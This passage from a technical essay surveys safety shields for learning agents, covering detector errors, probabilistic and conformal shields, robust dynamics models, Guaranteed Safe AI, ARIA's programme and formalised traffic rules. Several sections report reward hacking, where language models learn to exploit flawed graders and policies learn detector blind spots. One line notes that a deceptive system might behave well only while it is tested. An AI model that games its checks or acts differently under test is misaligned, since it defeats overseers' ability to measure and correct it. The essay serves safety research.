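Real misses are often correlated. Suppose the robot meets the same 100 neighbours every day for 50 days, and one person in 10,000 dresses in a way the detector never recognises. The average miss rate is still 1 in 10,000, and the expected number of breaches is still 0.5. But the chance of any breach falls to about 1 per cent, and if one occurs, the same neighbour will probably suffer about fifty.

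Correlated errors also make repeated readings less useful. Suppose a person is on the crossing half the time, and the detector misreads one frame in ten, whether or not someone is there. After three "clear" readings in a row, a program that treats the frames as independent calculates a 1 in 730 chance that someone is there. If each error persists through all three frames, as it might when the person wears a grey coat, the second and third readings add no information and the chance is still 1 in 10.

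Li, Chen and colleagues (2024) found this mistake in trained agents in *Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments*. A reward machine is an automaton that gives rewards as labelled events occur, like the automata in a restraining bolt. In one test, a cleaning robot had to make sure three chores were done in a kitchen it couldn't see from the foyer. Each chore had a one-in-three chance of being done already. One agent updated its belief at every step as if it had new evidence, so after t steps it put the chance that a chore was done at 1 − (2/3)ᵗ, or 98 per cent after ten steps. It wandered outside the kitchen and never did the work. Duties to act are especially vulnerable to this error, because an agent that wrongly believes it has done its duty has no reason to do it.

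The best method in these tests learned to estimate the automaton's state from the whole history, which avoids counting the same evidence twice. But *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026) points out that training a recurrent network to estimate beliefs this way requires perfect labels.

Extra detectors help less if they make the same mistakes. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of the automatic graders used to train language models. One of those studies reported that nine leading models acting as judges were equivalent to about two independent votes.

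### Reweighting actions by their safety

The rule layers described so far need a yes or no for each label. A detector usually produces a probability, and rounding it discards information. Neurosymbolic constraint layers keep the probability by connecting the neural networks to a logic program that can calculate with it. Yang, Marra and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields*, built such a layer in ProbLog, a programming language in which facts can have probabilities. The program combines three things:

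- the policy's probability for each action;
- the detector's probability for each fact, such as 0.2 for "a person is on the crossing";
- safety rules, which people write.

From these, ProbLog computes P(safe | s, a), the probability that action a is safe in state s. The shield multiplies each action's probability by this number, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

π⁺(a | s) = π(a | s) · P(safe | s, a) / P_π(safe | s)

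Here π is the original policy and π⁺ is the shielded one. P_π(safe | s) is the probability that the original policy acts safely in state s, which is the sum of π(a | s) · P(safe | s, a) over all actions a.

Suppose the robot's policy is to go with probability 0.6 and otherwise wait, and the detector estimates a 0.2 probability that a person is on the crossing.

| Action | Original probability | Probability of being safe | Product | New probability |
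|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.48 | 0.48 / 0.88 ≈ 0.55 |
| Wait | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.40 / 0.88 ≈ 0.45 |

The robot still goes 55 per cent of the time, so the risk of a breach falls from 12 per cent (0.6 × 0.2) to 10.9 per cent.

Yang and colleagues prove that the shielded policy is always at least as safe as the original. The gain in safety works out to the variance of P(safe | s, a) under the original policy divided by its mean, here 0.0096 / 0.88 ≈ 0.011. If the policy always goes, this variance is zero, so the shield doesn't change the policy unless the detector is completely certain of a person. A nearly certain policy hardly changes either. If the policy goes with probability 0.99 and the detector is 90 per cent sure that someone is there, the robot still goes 91 per cent of the time.

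The theorem also measures safety using the detector's probabilities. If a person is behind the robot but the detector places her in front of it, the shield makes the robot more likely to reverse into her.

Reweighting a finished policy is therefore a weak safeguard, so the method also relies on training to make the policy safer. The formula is differentiable, which lets the learning algorithm adjust the policy using gradients passed through the shield. Yang and colleagues add a training penalty of −log P_π⁺(safe | s), which grows as the shielded policy becomes less safe.

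Yang and colleagues tested the method in two games about collecting stars without touching fire, and in a racing game where the car must stay off the grass. The detectors were more than 99 per cent accurate. During training, the agents committed 51 per cent fewer violations than unshielded ones, and 24.5 per cent fewer than agents with a conventional shield that rounded every reading to 0 or 1. Yang and colleagues conclude that rounding harms safety, but most of the advantage must come from something else, probably from training through the shield. With perfect detectors, which leave nothing to round, their agents still committed 25.7 per cent fewer violations than those with the conventional shield.

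### Extending the method to whole manoeuvres

In the racing game, the conventional shield caused 18 per cent more violations than no shield at all, even with perfect detectors. Yang and colleagues explain that the sensor readings didn't capture the car's momentum. Looking further ahead reduces violations but makes the logic program grow quickly. In the game with moving fires, looking three steps ahead instead of one cut violations by about 30 per cent. Evaluating the program took a hundredth of a second for one step and 27 seconds for four.

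The shield that Ascari and colleagues published in November 2026 avoids this by learning the safety of whole manoeuvres, called options. An option is safe if its first step is safe and it then either ends or continues safely:

P(safe | s, o) = E[P(safe | s, a) · (end(s′) + (1 − end(s′)) · P(safe | s′, o))]

Here o is the option, a is its first action, s′ is the next state, and end(s′) is the probability that the option ends there. E is the average over possible actions and next states. If every option ends within N steps, applying this equation repeatedly gives the correct values within N rounds. Without a dynamics model, the agent can't compute the average, so it adjusts its estimates after each step it observes. The shield then reweights options by the same formula that Yang and colleagues use for single actions.

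On the map with the school and the military zone, agents that had learned these estimates in advance committed almost no violations. A second map tested foresight more directly by making the car repeat its previous move with probability 0.3, whatever the agent chose, so braking at the last moment was unreliable. On this map, the new shield cut violations by 98 per cent compared with a one-step shield when agents learned the estimates in advance, and by 75 per cent when they learned them along the way. The 98 per cent figure seems to exclude any violations committed while gathering data for the advance learning.

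Ascari and colleagues assumed correct rules and noise-free sensor readings, so these experiments don't show how well the shield works when labels are wrong. Correlated errors could distort its estimates. If a shadow makes each of 20 steps look 99 per cent safe, the shield estimates that the whole manoeuvre has a 0.99²⁰ ≈ 82 per cent chance of being safe. But all 20 readings concern the same shadow, so the true probability may still be 99 per cent.

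### Confidence thresholds

A designer can make the prohibition strict by setting a threshold τ, as Arkin's governor does, and blocking "forward" whenever the detector's probability that a person is present reaches τ. If that probability is 0.2, the robot may move forward when τ is 0.5 but must wait when τ is 0.05.

A threshold τ gives a guarantee only if the detector is well calibrated, which means, for example, that a person is present in 4 per cent of the scenes to which it assigns a probability of 0.04. The share of scenes containing a person, among those the rule lets through, is then below τ. This share is an average over scenes like those used to check the calibration, so it may be much higher at a particular crossing. The guarantee no longer holds if fog, a new camera or a new policy changes the mix of scenes.

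*Noisy Symbolic Abstractions for Deep RL* (2022) shows that a threshold can fail abruptly. In its experiments, agents looked for gold on a grid using detectors, and the researchers varied the size of the detectors' errors. Agents with a threshold did well while the errors were small in every square, but failed whenever one error was large enough to cross the threshold and misclassify a square. In *Learning Robust Reward Machines from Noisy Labels* (2024), the agent instead keeps a belief about which state the automaton is in, so one wrong reading need not determine what it concludes about the state.

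### Prediction sets with guaranteed coverage

Conformal prediction replaces the detector's best guess with a set of possible states. It needs calibration images with known true states that the detector did not see in training. For each image, a program computes an error score, such as 1 minus the probability that the detector gave to the true state. It then finds a cut-off that at most a share α of these scores exceed, with a small correction for the size of the sample. For a new image, the set contains every state whose score is within the cut-off. If the new image comes from the same distribution as the calibration images, then

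P(the true state is in the set) ≥ 1 − α

*Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues, 2025) builds a shield on this result. It starts with a shield for an agent that always knows its true state. The conformal shield permits an action only if the original shield permits it in every state in the set. If the robot's set contains both "clear" and "person", the conformal shield blocks the robot from going forward.

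The guaranteed coverage is an average over all images, so it can be high even if the detector often fails on the important ones. If a person is on the crossing in 2 per cent of images, a detector with 99 per cent coverage could miss the person in half of those images. Calibrating separately on images with people would avoid this, but it requires enough such images.

Coverage also depends on the policy. Scarbro and colleagues explain that the initial calibration data come from an unshielded agent that acts at random, while a shielded agent visits different states, where coverage may be lower. They want to guarantee that, with probability 1 − α, each permitted action leaves the agent able to keep its risk within a set limit, but they have not established this. They suggest collecting new calibration data with the shielded agent, recalibrating and repeating, but leave this to future work.

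They tested the shield on an aircraft-taxiing task, using a simulated wheeled robot in place of the plane. A model checker calculated how often the robot would leave the taxiway, given the detector's measured errors. Raising the coverage from 95 to 99.5 per cent reduced these failures but made the sets of possible states larger, so often no action was safe in every state and the robot got stuck. At 95 per cent coverage, the robot was more likely to complete its run than with a shield that used only the detector's best guess, but at higher coverage it was less likely to.

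### Shields for states the agent can't observe directly

One image may not show whether anyone is on the crossing, but the robot can also use earlier images and a model of how people move. A partially observable Markov decision process models this situation with a hidden true state and observations whose probabilities depend on that state. A shield for such a process keeps a belief, which assigns a probability to each possible state, and updates it after every action and observation.

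*Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro and Mangal, 2026) allows for uncertainty about the detector's error rates. The method uses labelled data to compute a range for the probability of each detector output in each true state. The shield tracks a set that contains every belief consistent with these ranges. It permits an action only if the probability that a shield with perfect perception would permit it is at least β under every belief in the set.

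One of their numerical examples fits the crossing. Suppose the robot's belief that the crossing is clear lies between 0.4 and 0.6. The detector reports "clear" with a probability of 0.7 to 0.9 when the crossing is clear, and 0.2 to 0.4 when someone is on it. After a "clear" report, the lowest belief is

0.4 × 0.7 / (0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.4) ≈ 0.54

and the highest is 0.87. If β is 0.6, the shield blocks "forward" because of the lower figure.

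The guarantee involves two probabilities. With probability at least λ, the labelled data give ranges that contain the true error rates. If they do, the agent stays safe for H steps with probability at least

(βγ)ᴴ

where γ is the minimum probability that an action permitted under perfect perception keeps the agent in the safe region. In the paper's four test problems γ is 1, so with β = 0.95 the guaranteed chance of staying safe for 20 steps is 0.95²⁰, or about 36 per cent. Raising it to 99 per cent would take a β of about 0.9995, at which the shield would probably block almost everything. The theorem also assumes that the shield always leaves the agent an action.

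Unlike conformal coverage, this guarantee can survive a change of policy, because the error-rate ranges are set separately for each state and don't depend on how often the agent visits it. It fails if fog or a dirty lens pushes the error rates outside those ranges. Persistent errors also break it, because the model treats each observation as an independent draw given the current state. If the detector misses the same person in every frame, each wrong reading raises the probability the shield assigns to the crossing being clear.

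Scarbro and Mangal ran each shield 200 times per setting. The table gives results for two tasks, with each shield at the threshold that produced the fewest failures. The remaining runs finished safely.

| What the shield uses | Taxiing: failed, stuck | Obstacle grid: failed, stuck |
|---|---|---|
| The current observation only | 8.5%, 91.5% | 1–2%, 98–99% |
| One belief, from estimated error rates | 35.5%, 15.5% | 16%, 52% |
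| A sample of the consistent beliefs | 26.5%, 26.5% | 8%, 86% |
| A set containing all consistent beliefs | 25.5%, 21.5% | 6%, 80% |

Using the full set of beliefs rather than a single belief reduced failures in both tasks, but a quarter of the taxiing runs still failed within 20 steps. On the obstacle grid, where 50 states produce only three observations, only 14 per cent of runs finished safely with the full set, compared with 32 per cent with the single belief. Using the full set was also too slow for the two larger problems. In one of these, balancing a pole, the observations nearly identified the state, and all the shields that could run completed 97 to 99 per cent of trials at their best settings.

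In a separate taxiing comparison, again at the settings with the fewest failures, the conformal shield failed in 12.5 per cent of runs and got stuck in 85.5 per cent. The full-set shield failed in 32 per cent and got stuck in 46 per cent. An older design by Carr and colleagues needs no exact error rates, because it permits only actions that are safe in every state consistent with the observations. But it treats a state with a 0.01 per cent probability the same as one with a 49 per cent probability, and in the taxiing task it blocked almost every run from the start.

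### Why training can raise the error rate

A detector's error rate also depends on where the policy takes it. Suppose a detector works perfectly at 99 of a town's 100 crossings but misses everyone at the last one because of low sun. Its miss rate averaged over crossings is 1 per cent. The rule layer makes the robot wait whenever someone is crossing at the other 99, but never at the sunny one, so a policy that learns to deliver quickly will learn to go that way, and the miss rate on its route will be 100 per cent.

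This happens even if the policy has no knowledge of the detector, as long as the agent can influence when errors occur, misses bring it more reward than correct labels, it encounters misses often enough to learn from them, and nothing else in training penalises the breaches. Separate error rates for each state are only a partial defence, because one state can include scenes with different miss rates. "A person is on the crossing" covers scenes at noon and at dusk, so a policy can change the miss rate within that state by changing when it arrives.

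The policy also learns to avoid places where false detections delay it. The rule layer may therefore intervene less as training goes on, and an operator can't tell from this whether the robot is behaving better or has learned what the detector misses.

Li and colleagues trained agents to drive a simulated car that had to fetch a package and return home without running a red light. The car's only camera faced forwards, so it couldn't see the light when reversing into the junction. The light was red less than half the time, so a labelling function with a 50 per cent threshold recorded no violation. An agent that relied on this label learned to reverse through the junction, even on red. An agent that used the probability itself waited in front of the light until it turned green. Both were trained on the true rewards, including a penalty for running the light, but the penalty came only when the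 car got home. By then, the first agent had no recorded violation to connect with the penalty, which probably explains why it didn't learn to wait.

More evidence comes from language models, where an automatic grader acts as the labelling function. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained models on decimal arithmetic and planted errors in the grader. When the grader accepted answers that were close but wrong, the share of wrong answers it accepted rose to nearly 100 per cent by about step 50. When it accepted any response containing the word "python", the model learned to write code-like text with arbitrary results. Gupta and Joshi report that the model's final accuracy was 0.6 per cent, compared with 85.6 per cent under a correct grader.

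The grader's initial error rate predicted the damage poorly. In another test, Egashira and colleagues made the grader accept close answers only if they were on one side of the correct value. This halved the range of wrong answers it accepted, yet the models ended up worse. Graders that nobody has tampered with can fail in the same way. Gupta and Joshi describe a language-model judge that was susceptible to stock opening phrases. After a model was trained against it, 94 per cent of the model's outputs consisted of "Thought Process:".

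Many errors do much less harm. A policy can't learn to exploit random errors, because nothing it does makes them more likely. In one study in the review, reversing the rewards for 40 per cent of questions only lowered a model's final score on a mathematics test from 75.85 to 72.02 per cent. Systematic errors can also fade. Egashira and colleagues found that a model used a trigger phrase less over time, and did not learn to exploit it, when the phrase was rare at first and tended to accompany wrong answers.

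Training can teach an agent to avoid situations where its detector is uncertain. In another test by Li and colleagues, a robot car had to touch a pillar of a particular colour. The detector was least certain at the edge of touching distance, and the agent could resolve the doubt by driving closer. Training with the true rewards gave it a reason to do so. The traffic-light agent was also trained with true rewards, so they are not enough when the penalty comes late.

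None of these experiments measured the effect in a shielded robot with a camera, so its size there is unknown. They do suggest that checking some of the labels against the truth could help. When Egashira and colleagues used a correct grader at every tenth step, models that had stalled mostly recovered, but preventing a collapse took one at every second step. For the delivery robot, a person could check video of its crossings for missed pedestrians. The video should come from the robot's own trips after training, because a miss rate measured under another policy may not apply to the trained policy.

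## Shields computed from a learned model of consequences

Even if the delivery robot's detector never makes a mistake, a shield still needs a dynamics model, whose probabilities for a real street must be estimated from data. If an estimate is too low, the shield can permit an action that is too risky despite correct labels and logic.

### How far to trust a count

An engineer films 1,000 people standing at the edge of the crossing, and 20 of them step out within a second. The obvious estimate of the probability is 2 per cent, but another 1,000 people would give a slightly different count. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far off such an estimate is likely to be. If p is the true probability and p̂ is the share observed in n independent samples, then

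P(|p̂ − p| ≥ ε) ≤ 2e^(−2nε²)

Setting the right-hand side to 0.01 and solving for ε gives the margin of error at 99 per cent confidence:

ε = √(ln 200 / 2n)

With 1,000 samples the margin is about 0.05, and with 100,000 it is about 0.005, so a hundred times as much data makes it only ten times smaller. Statisticians call this kind of guarantee "probably approximately correct". "Probably" allows for the chance that the sample is unrepresentative, and "approximately" allows for the width of the interval.

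Hoeffding's inequality works for any value of p, so its interval is wider than necessary for rare events. For their robust shields, Hamel-De le Court and colleagues use the Clopper–Pearson interval, which is calculated directly from the binomial distribution and is much narrower near 0 and 1. The table gives the upper end of each 99 per cent interval when 2 per cent of the people in the sample stepped out.

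| People observed | Hoeffding | Clopper–Pearson |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 18.3% | 8.9% |
| 1,000 | 7.1% | 3.4% |
| 10,000 | 3.6% | 2.4% |
| 100,000 | 2.5% | 2.1% |

Suppose a shield uses the upper end of the confidence interval as its risk estimate and permits a risk of up to 5 per cent. After 100 observations, it keeps the robot at the kerb with either interval. After 1,000, it lets the robot go with the Clopper–Pearson interval but not with Hoeffding's.

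The shield relies on all the probabilities in the dynamics model at once. If the robot's model has 1,000 states, four actions and five possible next states for each action in each state, it contains 20,000 probabilities. With a separate 99 per cent interval for each, up to 200 intervals could be expected to miss the true value. The usual correction divides the 1 per cent chance of error among the intervals, so that each may fail with a probability of only 0.01/20,000. At 1,000 samples, this widens Hoeffding's margin only modestly, from 0.05 to 0.09, because the margin depends only on the logarithm of the number of probabilities. Collecting the data is a larger burden, since 1,000 samples of every action in every state come to four million.

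Sampling also can't prove that something never happens. If none of 1,000 people steps out, the Clopper–Pearson interval still extends to about 0.5 per cent. Over 20 such steps, the shield has to allow for a 10 per cent risk from an event that nobody has seen. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues let the engineer either list the possible transitions or assume that each has at least some minimum probability. With a minimum of 1 per cent, about 530 trials that all end in the same state are enough to rule out any other. If a child runs out one time in 500, that assumption is false, and there is about a one-in-three chance that she runs out in none of the 530 trials. The model then gives that event a probability of zero.

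### Safety under the worst model in the set

The intervals leave the engineer with a whole set of possible dynamics models. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues treat the problem as a game in which the agent picks actions and an imaginary adversary picks the most harmful probabilities that the intervals allow. For each state s, a program computes β(s), the lowest risk of a breach that the agent can secure against this adversary. It is 1 where a breach has already happened, and elsewhere

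β(s) = minₐ max_P Σ P(s′ | s, a) · β(s′)

where the minimum is over the agent's actions, the maximum is over the models in the set, and the sum is over possible next states.

The agent starts with a violation budget equal to the permitted risk. At each step it chooses probabilities for its actions and assigns a new budget, no smaller than β, to every possible next state. The shield accepts the choice if the expected new budget, under the worst model in the set, is no larger than the current one.

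Dividing the budget in advance solves the problem of the dispatcher who tosses a coin to send the robot down one of two streets. With a fair coin and a 50 per cent limit on breaches, the agent can assign a budget of 100 per cent to the first street and nothing to the second. If the engineer knows only that the coin picks the first street between 45 and 55 per cent of the time, the budget there has to allow for the worst case, 55 per cent, and can be at most 0.50/0.55, or about 91 per cent. The robot then has to drive carefully on at least 9 per cent of its trips down that street, only because the engineer doesn't know the coin's exact bias.

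Two main theorems support the method. The first establishes soundness. If the set contains the true probabilities, every policy the shield accepts keeps the risk within the limit, and the agent always has an acceptable choice. The second establishes near-optimality. The best policy under the shield earns almost as much reward as the best safe policy, and the gap closes as the intervals narrow and the computation of β becomes exact.

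The second theorem, on near-optimality, also requires that the safest policy's risk be below the allowed limit and that the shield's simplified model leave out nothing random. A Pac-Man shield can ignore the coins in the maze, for example, because Pac-Man's path determines which ones are left. But in one of the paper's tests, on streaming media, the shield ignores a buffer that fills and empties at random. The theorem therefore doesn't seem to apply there, although soundness doesn't depend on this condition.

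In the paper's Pac-Man test, the guarantee is that, with at least 95 per cent confidence, every policy the shield accepts, during training or afterwards, has at most a 5 per cent probability of running into the ghost in a game. The guarantee assumes that the labels are right, the samples are independent draws from the real dynamics, those dynamics stay the same, and the list of possible transitions or the minimum probability is correct.

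The 5 per cent risk applies separately to each game, but an unrepresentative sample affects every game played with that shield. If a manufacturer installs one such shield in 10,000 robots, the guarantee most probably covers all of them, but there is a chance of up to 5 per cent that it covers none. The manufacturer therefore shouldn't expect 5 per cent of the robots, or 500, to be faulty.

### What more data buys

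Hamel-De le Court and colleagues tested their shields in six small simulated tasks, with between 10 and 20,000 samples of each action in each state. The Pac-Man map measured only 7 by 10 cells, but the shield's model had 4,624 states, so 20,000 samples per state would require more than 92 million simulated moves for each available action. In another task, an agent that stepped on a bomb had a duty to reach a medical post within about ten steps and stay there for one more step.

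They compared the robust shields with one built from the true probabilities and one that treated the observed shares as exact. With small samples, the robustly shielded agents stayed well inside the limit but earned lower rewards. As the samples grew, their rewards approached those of agents whose shield used the true probabilities. In a slippery version of Pac-Man, small samples left the intervals so wide that no policy could meet the limit in the worst case, so the program couldn't build a robust shield. The shield that treated the observed shares as exact often allowed high rewards, but it frequently missed the required safety level at small and moderate sample sizes.

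The experiments provide better evidence about caution than about safety. Four of the six tasks required only a 0.5 probability of compliance, and each evaluation used 15 episodes, too few to distinguish 99 per cent compliance from 95 per cent. The case for safety under the stricter limits therefore rests mainly on the theorem.

### Continuous and unknown dynamics

Counting works only if the agent keeps returning to the same states. A walking robot's joint angles and speeds vary continuously, so it never returns to exactly the same state. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) uses a statistical model whose predictions are bell curves, narrow near past data and wide far from it. The shield also has a simple backup controller and an invariant set, a region where that controller can keep the system indefinitely.

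Before each action, the shield predicts what would happen if the agent took it and the backup controller then ran for a set number of steps. The prediction for each step is an ellipsoid. If every ellipsoid lies inside the safe region and the last lies inside the invariant set, the agent may take the action. Otherwise the backup controller acts instead. With a permitted risk of 1 in 10,000 per step, a run of 1,000 steps should stay safe with a probability of at least 90 per cent.

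That figure assumes a correct backup controller and invariant set, a start inside the set, accurate error bars and predictions that are close to bell curves. The published formula seems to make the ellipsoids too small. It calculates their size from a one-dimensional bell curve, but in two dimensions an ellipse of that size misses about 1 state in 1,000, not 1 in 10,000. The mistake is harmless if the only danger is a single straight boundary.

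By the end of training, the shielded agents committed no violations on any of ten tasks, but they sometimes earned much less reward. In one task, an agent had to move a cart at a set speed while balancing a pole on it. The shielded agent earned 30.7 points, while an agent trained under an ordinary safety constraint earned 152 and failed in 2 per cent of episodes. On the hardest task, a one-legged hopping robot with 11 state variables, the shield intervened at every step, so the backup controller alone kept the robot upright for 1,000 steps and earned its 1,000 points. The researchers had derived that controller from the simulator's dynamics, which the method otherwise treats as unknown.

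Goodall and Belardinelli's other shield, RECREG, learns its fallback policy as well. For small worlds it has three modes. The exact mode uses the true transition probabilities, so its limit holds from the start of training. The model-based mode estimates them from counts. The model-free mode learns the risk of each action directly, and its proof covers only what the agent converges to after unlimited training. All three assume that if an action is too risky, the danger appears within a fixed number of steps, H.

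In the model-based mode, the guarantee requires the agent to have tried every action in every state a number of times on the order of

(H/ε)² · |S| · log(|A||S|/δ)

Here ε is the permitted error in the risk, |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, and δ is the permitted chance that the estimates are off. With H = 10, ε = 0.01, 1,000 states, four actions and δ = 0.01, this comes to about 13 billion tries of each action in each state. In practice RECREG needed far fewer tries. After ordinary training, it reached the required safety level in almost all of the small test worlds, and most of the shortfalls were in the larger ones.

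Goodall and Belardinelli also compared RECREG's exact mode with ProbShield, the method from *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, which divides a risk budget among next states as the robust shield does. RECREG earned more reward on all four tasks, including 26.3 points against 19.0 on a grid with bombs. Each method fell slightly short of its safety target on one task, within the reported margin of error. ProbShield has the stronger theorem about reward, but its agent must also learn how to divide the budget among many possible next states, and on these tasks that difficulty outweighed the theoretical advantage. The robust shield may have the same difficulty in larger worlds.

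Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli (2025), in *PROSH*, do without a dynamics model altogether. Their shield uses a cost critic, a neural network that estimates the lowest future cost the agent can expect after each action. The agent carries a cost budget. If its chosen mix of actions would exceed the budget, the shield adds just enough of the action that the critic rates safest to bring the expected cost back down. The bound is

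expected cost ≤ budget + 2Δ / (1 − γ)

where Δ is the critic's largest error in any state and γ is the discount factor for costs. With γ = 0.99 and a largest error of only 0.1, the second term is 20. In the two tests with running robots the budget was 10, so the bound would allow three times that. Δ is also hard to measure, because it covers states that the agent has never visited. And since the bound concerns an average, a robot that causes no harm on nine trips and a crash with a cost of 100 on the tenth is still within a budget of 10.

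ProSh performed better in experiments than the bound suggests. In both running tasks, it stayed within its limit throughout training. In two tasks where the agent circled inside a boundary, it did so after a short initial period. In two others, where a robot had to steer around hazards to a goal, its average cost stayed below the limit of 5, but the spread between runs extended above it. The only safer agent in those two tasks earned almost no reward. ProSh's proof that shielding sacrifices no reward covers only deterministic environments.

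| Method | What somebody has to supply | What the guarantee limits | When it holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust shield | Samples of every action in every state, and the possible transitions or a minimum probability | Probability of a breach | Once the samples are in |
| Gaussian-process shield | A backup controller and its invariant set | Probability of leaving the safe region | Once the model's error bars are accurate |
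| RECREG, model-based | A horizon within which danger shows up | Probability of a breach | After enough tries of every action in every state, with a good enough fallback |
| ProSh | A cost signal and a budget | Expected cost, plus an allowance for the critic's error | Throughout, but the allowance may be large at first |

### Who keeps the agent safe while it gathers data?

Measuring on the street how often people get hurt when the robot rolls forward with someone on the crossing would put people in danger. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues avoid this by drawing their samples from a simulator. The confidence level then applies to the simulator, which may not match the street. If simulated pedestrians always stop at the kerb and real ones don't, more samples will only increase the statistical confidence in a wrong model.

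Under the Gaussian-process shield, the agent gathers its own data, but the shield uses the model still being learned to decide when to switch to the backup controller. Violations did occur early in training, before the model's error bars were accurate. A designer could run the backup controller alone until they are, which is safe if its invariant set is right, but the model would learn only about the states that the controller visits. ProSh has the same weakness early in training, when its critic has been trained on little data. Its designers suggest a safety margin that shrinks as the critic improves.

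*Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux, 2025) keeps the learned model out of the safety proof. The shield is given a list of every state that could follow each action, without probabilities, and a fallback controller that is safe whichever of those states follows. If the agent's plan might become unsafe within the next few steps, the shield uses a second model, which may be learned, to choose the safe action with the highest predicted reward. An error in this second model can reduce the agent's reward but can't make it break the rules. In grid worlds, looking only a few steps ahead was sometimes enough to find the best route, even after the surroundings changed and without retraining. The list is difficult to write because, as with the original shields, somebody has to know everything that could happen.

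### Verifying advanced AI against a world model

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes the same approach for AI systems far more capable than a delivery robot. Each system would have a world model that describes mathematically how the AI affects its surroundings, a safety specification that defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a proof or a numerical bound showing that the AI meets the specification in that model. The world model should also allow for uncertainty that nobody can express as a probability, as the robust shield does on a small scale with its set of possible dynamics.

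Dalrymple and colleagues argue mainly that testing can't provide enough assurance for dangerous systems. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months before its release, but users found ways round its safeguards within a day. Testing also relies on later use resembling the test conditions, and a deceptive system might recognise a test and behave well only during it. They compare AI with bridges. About a quarter of those built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, but better engineering theory later brought the rate below 0.4 per cent per decade.

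An obvious objection is that nobody has such a world model or knows how to get one. By definition, it must cover all potential future effects that matter to the specification. Even a small Pac-Man maze can require tens of millions of samples, and the effects of a general-purpose assistant depend on what millions of people do with its answers. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that the model need not be exact. It can be cautious by including more possibilities than really exist, and the verifier can work with several models at once. But a more cautious model also permits less, and in slippery Pac-Man the set of models was at first so wide that no policy passed. The dispute is therefore about whether a set of models can include the real world and still be narrow enough to permit useful work, which success in small simulations doesn't settle for an open-ended system.

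A second objection is that the world changes, partly in response to the AI. Dalrymple and colleagues use this point against testing, because a million safe miles are weaker evidence if people begin to drive more aggressively around driverless cars. The objection applies equally to a world model fitted to the old behaviour. Their best defence is that an explicit model's assumptions are at least written down, so others can check them and notice when one fails.

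Specifications raise a similar problem because "harm" has no agreed formal definition. The proposal points to existing theories of harm and causation, and suggests defining harm separately for each use. Its definition of "guaranteed" also allows for cases where no proof is available, accepting an estimated bound that becomes reliable only as computing power increases.

### The UK programme in 2026

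The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is funding work on this idea through its £59 million *Safeguarded AI* programme, which Dalrymple first directed. The original plan was to build tools for world models and proofs, train AI to use them, and test the result in areas such as energy grids. ARIA hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper" that verifies the AI's actions.

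Much of that plan has changed. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that he had stopped selecting a team to develop the specialised AI because frontier models were improving so fast that he expected them to gain many of the necessary skills anyway. The £18 million set aside for that work went to the tools instead. ARIA later dropped the planned second phase of physical applications, but the first-phase projects continued, including one on pharmaceutical supply chains.

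Nora Ammann, the programme's new director, set out the new plan in May 2026. In *Safeguarded AI*, she judges that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient by having AI agents produce formally verified software and hardware, starting with cybersecurity. A funding call open until 1 July 2026 invited teams to build and verify security-critical components or to attack them. The programme ends in late 2027.

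ARIA's change of plan moves the first applications to an area where world models are easier to obtain. ARIA didn't say that such models had proved too hard to build, so the change is not evidence against them. Much of the model of a computer program is the program itself, so it doesn't need estimates of things like how often a pedestrian steps off the kerb. There is also a precedent in formally verified components such as the seL4 microkernel, the core of an operating system, which withstood sustained attack by professional testers on real systems, including a manned helicopter.

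The programme still plans to address grids, transport and medical devices later, but these are harder to model. Ammann expects that as AI agents produce more of the proofs, trust will depend increasingly on the specifications and assumptions behind them. Part of the programme therefore funds tools that help people find hidden assumptions, and monitors that check whether the world still behaves as the model predicts.

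## Traffic duties in driverless cars

Streets are much harder to model than software, but driverless cars already drive on them. By October 2025, Waymo's robotaxis were covering about two million miles a week, according to *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), a notice from the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). Each car has to apply laws written for human drivers to a scene that its software has interpreted from sensor data.

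### An overtaking rule and its exceptions

Australians drive on the left and normally overtake on the right. Rule 141 of Queensland's road rules forbids passing a vehicle on its left, but makes exceptions. On a multi-lane road, a driver may pass in a marked lane on the left if it is safe. A driver may also pass on the left of a vehicle that is turning right and signalling.

A paper in the *Proceedings of the International Workshop on Methodologies for Translating Legal Norms into Formal Representations* (2023) shows how to translate such a rule. The researchers first split it into simple statements, such as "the driver is overtaking the vehicle on its left". They then mark what is obligatory, forbidden or permitted, arrange the result as if-then rules, and convert these into defeasible deontic logic. In the notation used earlier for the pedestrian crossing, a simplified version would be:

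- q₁: ⇒ O(¬pass_left)
- q₂: multi_lane, safe_on_left ⇝ O(pass_left)
- q₃: turning_right, signalling_right ⇝ O(pass_left)

If the car ahead is waiting to turn right with its indicator on, q₃ defeats the ban. But a camera that picks up only the right-hand lamp of a broken-down car's hazard lights may set both labels in q₃ to true, which lifts the ban by mistake.

*Advising Autonomous Cars about the Rules of the Road* (2022) describes how Rizaldi put the overtaking sections of the German road code into linear temporal logic and verified the result with the proof assistant Isabelle. *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* (2020) still found no comprehensive formalised set of traffic rules in the literature.

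*Advising Autonomous Cars* proposes a weaker kind of rule layer, which tells the driving software which rules apply but leaves the decision to the software. This works even with software that only the company that makes it can inspect, but it can't stop a car that doesn't follow the advice.

### Why "safe" is not an ordinary label

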